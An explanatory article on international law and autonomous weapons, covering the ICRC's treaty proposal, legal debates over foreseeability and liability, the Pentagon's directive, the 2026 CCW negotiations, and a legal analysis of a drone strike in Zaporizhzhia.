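The ICRC wants a new treaty to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. One of its officials stressed in August that it is not asking states to ban all autonomous weapons, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

The ICRC calls a weapon "unpredictable" if its user can't understand, predict and explain how it functions and what effects it will have. It compares using a weapon with unknowable effects to firing blind. The user needs "a reasonable degree of certainty", not perfect knowledge. The ICRC derives much of this from existing law, which prohibits weapons that nobody can aim at a specific military target or whose effects nobody can limit.

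The ICRC also considers an attack indiscriminate if the commander doesn't know which objects, if any, other than enemy military vehicles could trigger a strike. Taken literally, this would rule out almost every learned detector wherever other objects are present, because nobody can list everything a detector might mistake for an enemy military vehicle. Elsewhere, the ICRC limits the commander's duty to changes that people could reasonably foresee. With that limit, the rule would require a serious search for likely confusions, perhaps by testing the drone on the region's buses, lorries and farm machinery. That is workable, but the rule would again not cover confusions that nobody thought of.

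The paper is unclear about which learning weapons it would ban. Its main argument concerns machine learning that can change a weapon's behaviour after activation, but its closing list of weapons likely to be unpredictable includes any that "incorporate machine learning". The armoured-vehicle drone described at the start has a model that is frozen before launch, so it could be legal under the narrower wording but illegal under the broader one. Terminal guidance isn't affected, because the ICRC excludes weapons that only lock on to a target chosen beforehand.

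The ICRC's view of swarms is much like Reid's. It points out that predictions of a complex swarm's behaviour have to rest on probability distributions tied to anticipated conditions, and it doubts that a commander could reasonably foresee the effects on that basis. The weakness is that such predictions leave out conditions nobody anticipated. The use of probability can't itself be the objection, since artillery officers have long relied on statistics about where shells land.

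The proposed ban on targeting people has a different basis. The law protects soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, and a soldier's status can change within seconds. To a sensor, someone putting down a rifle may look much like someone about to raise it. Surrender is foreseeable, but people surrender in too many ways for a fixed target profile to cover.

Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. They would have limits on time, area and number of attacks, and could operate only where there are no civilians. Where feasible, a person would have to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off. Where that is not feasible, the weapon would need a way to destroy or disable itself.

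These limits would help against surprises, but they would also keep autonomous weapons out of towns, which an army that is losing a town would find hard to accept. The ICRC argues that bans work best before armies start using a weapon, as with lasers designed to blind people. With landmines, states tried restrictions in 1980 and 1996 before most of them banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. If the reports from Ukraine are right, autonomous weapons have already been used, so it is too late to ban them before their first use.

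### When nobody could have known

Michael Schmitt, an American law professor, argued in a 2013 reply to critics of autonomous weapons that existing law is enough. Whoever decides where and when to use the weapon is responsible for that decision, even without controlling each attack. Sending a drone known to confuse buses with tanks into a busy town would already be illegal. The same drone might be lawful in an empty desert, so a general ban would also forbid harmless uses.

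The Lieber Institute article similarly argues that the law has never required certainty. Circumstances can also change while an ordinary long-range missile is in the air. The law requires people to make a reasonable assessment in good faith, using the information they have or should have, and doesn't hold them liable for every civilian death.

This works well for known weaknesses. But if the harm was a complete surprise, the commander may have acted reasonably, and civilians may have died without anyone breaking the law. That can happen with ordinary weapons too, such as when a missile's fin jams. However, a learned detector can fail in far more ways than a fin, and engineers can't inspect most of them in advance.

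The phrase "should have had" covers part of the gap, because people can sometimes foresee that a weapon will be unreliable without foreseeing the particular mistake. A commander may not know what a detector will do in thick smoke, but if the training pictures contained no smoke, the commander should know that its test results don't apply there.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz, who argues against Schmitt's position, doubts that anyone would face prosecution if a weapon killed unforeseeably while out of contact, because international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack. He is probably right about prosecution, but a state is also responsible for its armed forces and can owe compensation for their violations even if no individual is convicted. It owes nothing under these rules if there was no violation, which is the hard case here.

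He wants enforceable duties for states that use unpredictable weapons and liability for the companies that build them. If that liability applied regardless of fault, victims' families would receive compensation even after a failure no one could have foreseen, and manufacturers would have a reason to look harder for failures, though it wouldn't prevent the first accident.

Judging each attack separately also hides how small risks add up over many missions. A commander might reasonably accept the risk of each attack, and nobody could predict which drone would kill civilians by mistake. But an army that sends out enough drones can foresee that one eventually will. After the first such accident, the next is harder to call a surprise, provided the army investigates and shares its findings with its other commanders.

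### What the Pentagon asks for, and what Russia doesn't

The US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version, permits weapons that pick their own targets, but developers must first test the hardware and software under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and uses plausible countermeasures. If the system later changes, for instance through machine learning, they must test it again. Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use, though the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this requirement when there is an urgent military need.

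The requirement to test against an adapting enemy addresses Reid's main complaint more directly than most legal texts do, although testers still have to invent the enemy's adaptations. The directive sets no maximum failure rate or minimum number of trials, so officials have to decide how much confidence is enough.

Pentagon policy requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Just Security notes that this phrase has no agreed definition, and that American diplomats said in 2016 that it was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the situation. The policy doesn't require constant control, so planning a search for an hour when no school buses are running could count as exercising judgment, even if nobody watches the attack. A vague standard can adapt to conditions its drafters never imagined, but it is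 also hard for an outsider to show that the Pentagon has broken it.

The directive may have changed by now, since the White House's 90-day deadline for updating it passed on 3 September 2026. On 24 July Just Security still described the update as pending, and there is no clear public sign of a new version. *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reported in June that the president was directing the armed forces and security agencies to adopt AI faster.

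In an automatic transcript of a September 2026 meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records Russia's delegate as saying that existing law fully applies to weapons with AI, that there were no convincing arguments for further restrictions, and that such weapons could reduce the harm war does. He called human control important but wanted each state to choose its own forms of it.

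The Pentagon directive and the Russian statement both leave the amount of human control open. The directive publicly commits the Pentagon to realistic testing and to repeating it after changes, while the Russian statement contains nothing about testing that anyone could check. The comparison is a little unfair, since the directive was written for officials and the statement was a speech to diplomats. Neither text shows how carefully either military tests its weapons in practice.

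### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

States have discussed a treaty on autonomous weapons in Geneva, mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts particular weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The convention has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any party can block a proposal. A group of government experts spent 2024 to 2026 drafting what an agreement might contain.

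The December 2025 draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, called on states to ensure that those responsible for using a weapon could adequately anticipate and control its effects. According to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the July 2026 draft prohibited using an autonomous weapon if its effects couldn't be anticipated and limited as the law requires. It also called for testing in "realistic and variable operational environments". However, it no longer limited targets to objects that are military by nature, and it didn't ban targeting people.

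Even the word "anticipated" was in dispute. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, one delegation wanted to keep it and argued that the legal standard looks ahead but is "not of perfect prediction". That is a fair description of existing law. It also means that a strong-sounding rule might require little, because a forecast can be reasonable and still miss what goes wrong.

The experts adopted their report on 4 September 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told the September meeting that the report requires human judgment and control, and lists ways to reduce risk at each stage of a weapon's life. These measures rest on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. This sounds weaker than a prohibition, though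 a short speech will be vaguer than a legal text. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed, according to the United Nations transcript. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) argued that the result fell short of the progress made but was enough to start negotiating a treaty.

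Türkiye drew the opposite conclusion. In another United Nations transcript, its delegate insisted that the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard, don't require constant human control, and should not lead to a binding treaty. The states had agreed on the wording more than on what it requires.

In November the convention's parties met for five days to decide what to do with the report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol, according to Jurist. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 supporters during the conference, although Jurist describes them as supporting a treaty or being open to negotiating one. Most of these states argued that the laws of war were not written for automated targeting. The United States preferred voluntary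 norms. Russia said that existing law was sufficient and that any agreement had to balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests.

Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that an early proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had majority support. By about 2 a.m. on the last night, delegates were discussing whether to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and its chief delegate reportedly said that Moscow hadn't authorised negotiations of any kind. By 3:30 a.m., both had been removed from the text.

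On 21 November 2026 the conference told the expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. States will decide later whether it will be binding. Switzerland, which presided, called the decision a significant step forward, but the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Løvold, a critic of the outcome, calls the process non-committal and thinks supporters of a treaty will have to pursue it elsewhere. They could write one without Russia and the United States, as states did with anti-personnel mines, but it wouldn't bind countries that stayed out.

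### Who could have foreseen the deaths in Zaporizhzhia

The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia had no radio link, and Ukrainian experts think its target was a petrol station. If they are right, somebody selected that particular station, although Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim" and asks who intended the deaths. An attack breaks the rules on proportionality if someone expected it to cause too much civilian harm, even if nobody intended the deaths or identified the victims.

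The people who chose the station had to judge before launch whether it was a lawful target. Petrol stations are normally civilian. This one could have become a military target, for example by supplying army vehicles, but public evidence doesn't show whether it did. If it didn't, the attack was illegal regardless of how well the drone's software worked.

If the station was a lawful target, the planners still had to estimate the harm to civilians. They could foresee that people would be near a petrol station in a city and that burning propane might kill some of them. They could also have known that apartment buildings stood along the drone's route, since the drone carried pictures of it. Nobody could have foreseen which wall it would hit or which three people would be sheltering there, but the law doesn't require planners to predict such details.

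The engineers knew that the system was experimental. According to Ukraine, Russia had been testing these drones since May. If earlier ones had flown into buildings, then by July the engineers, and any commander they told, could have foreseen another crash. If none had, the engineers could still have foreseen that a low-flying drone might miscalculate the height of a building. Showing what a particular person knew would require flight records and messages that aren't public.

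After launch, nobody could carry out the duty to call off the attack. Russia could argue that Ukrainian jamming made a radio link useless, so this precaution wasn't feasible. The ICRC would answer that using an autonomous weapon doesn't excuse attackers from precautions that were feasible with another weapon. If a drone on a fibre-optic cable could have reached the station, for instance, Article 57 may have required the attackers to use it.

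The ICRC's proposed treaty might not cover this drone if a person had already chosen the petrol station as its target. If the treaty did apply, the attack would break two of its simplest limits, because a petrol station isn't military by nature and civilians were present. An officer could have checked both before launch without knowing how predictable the software was.
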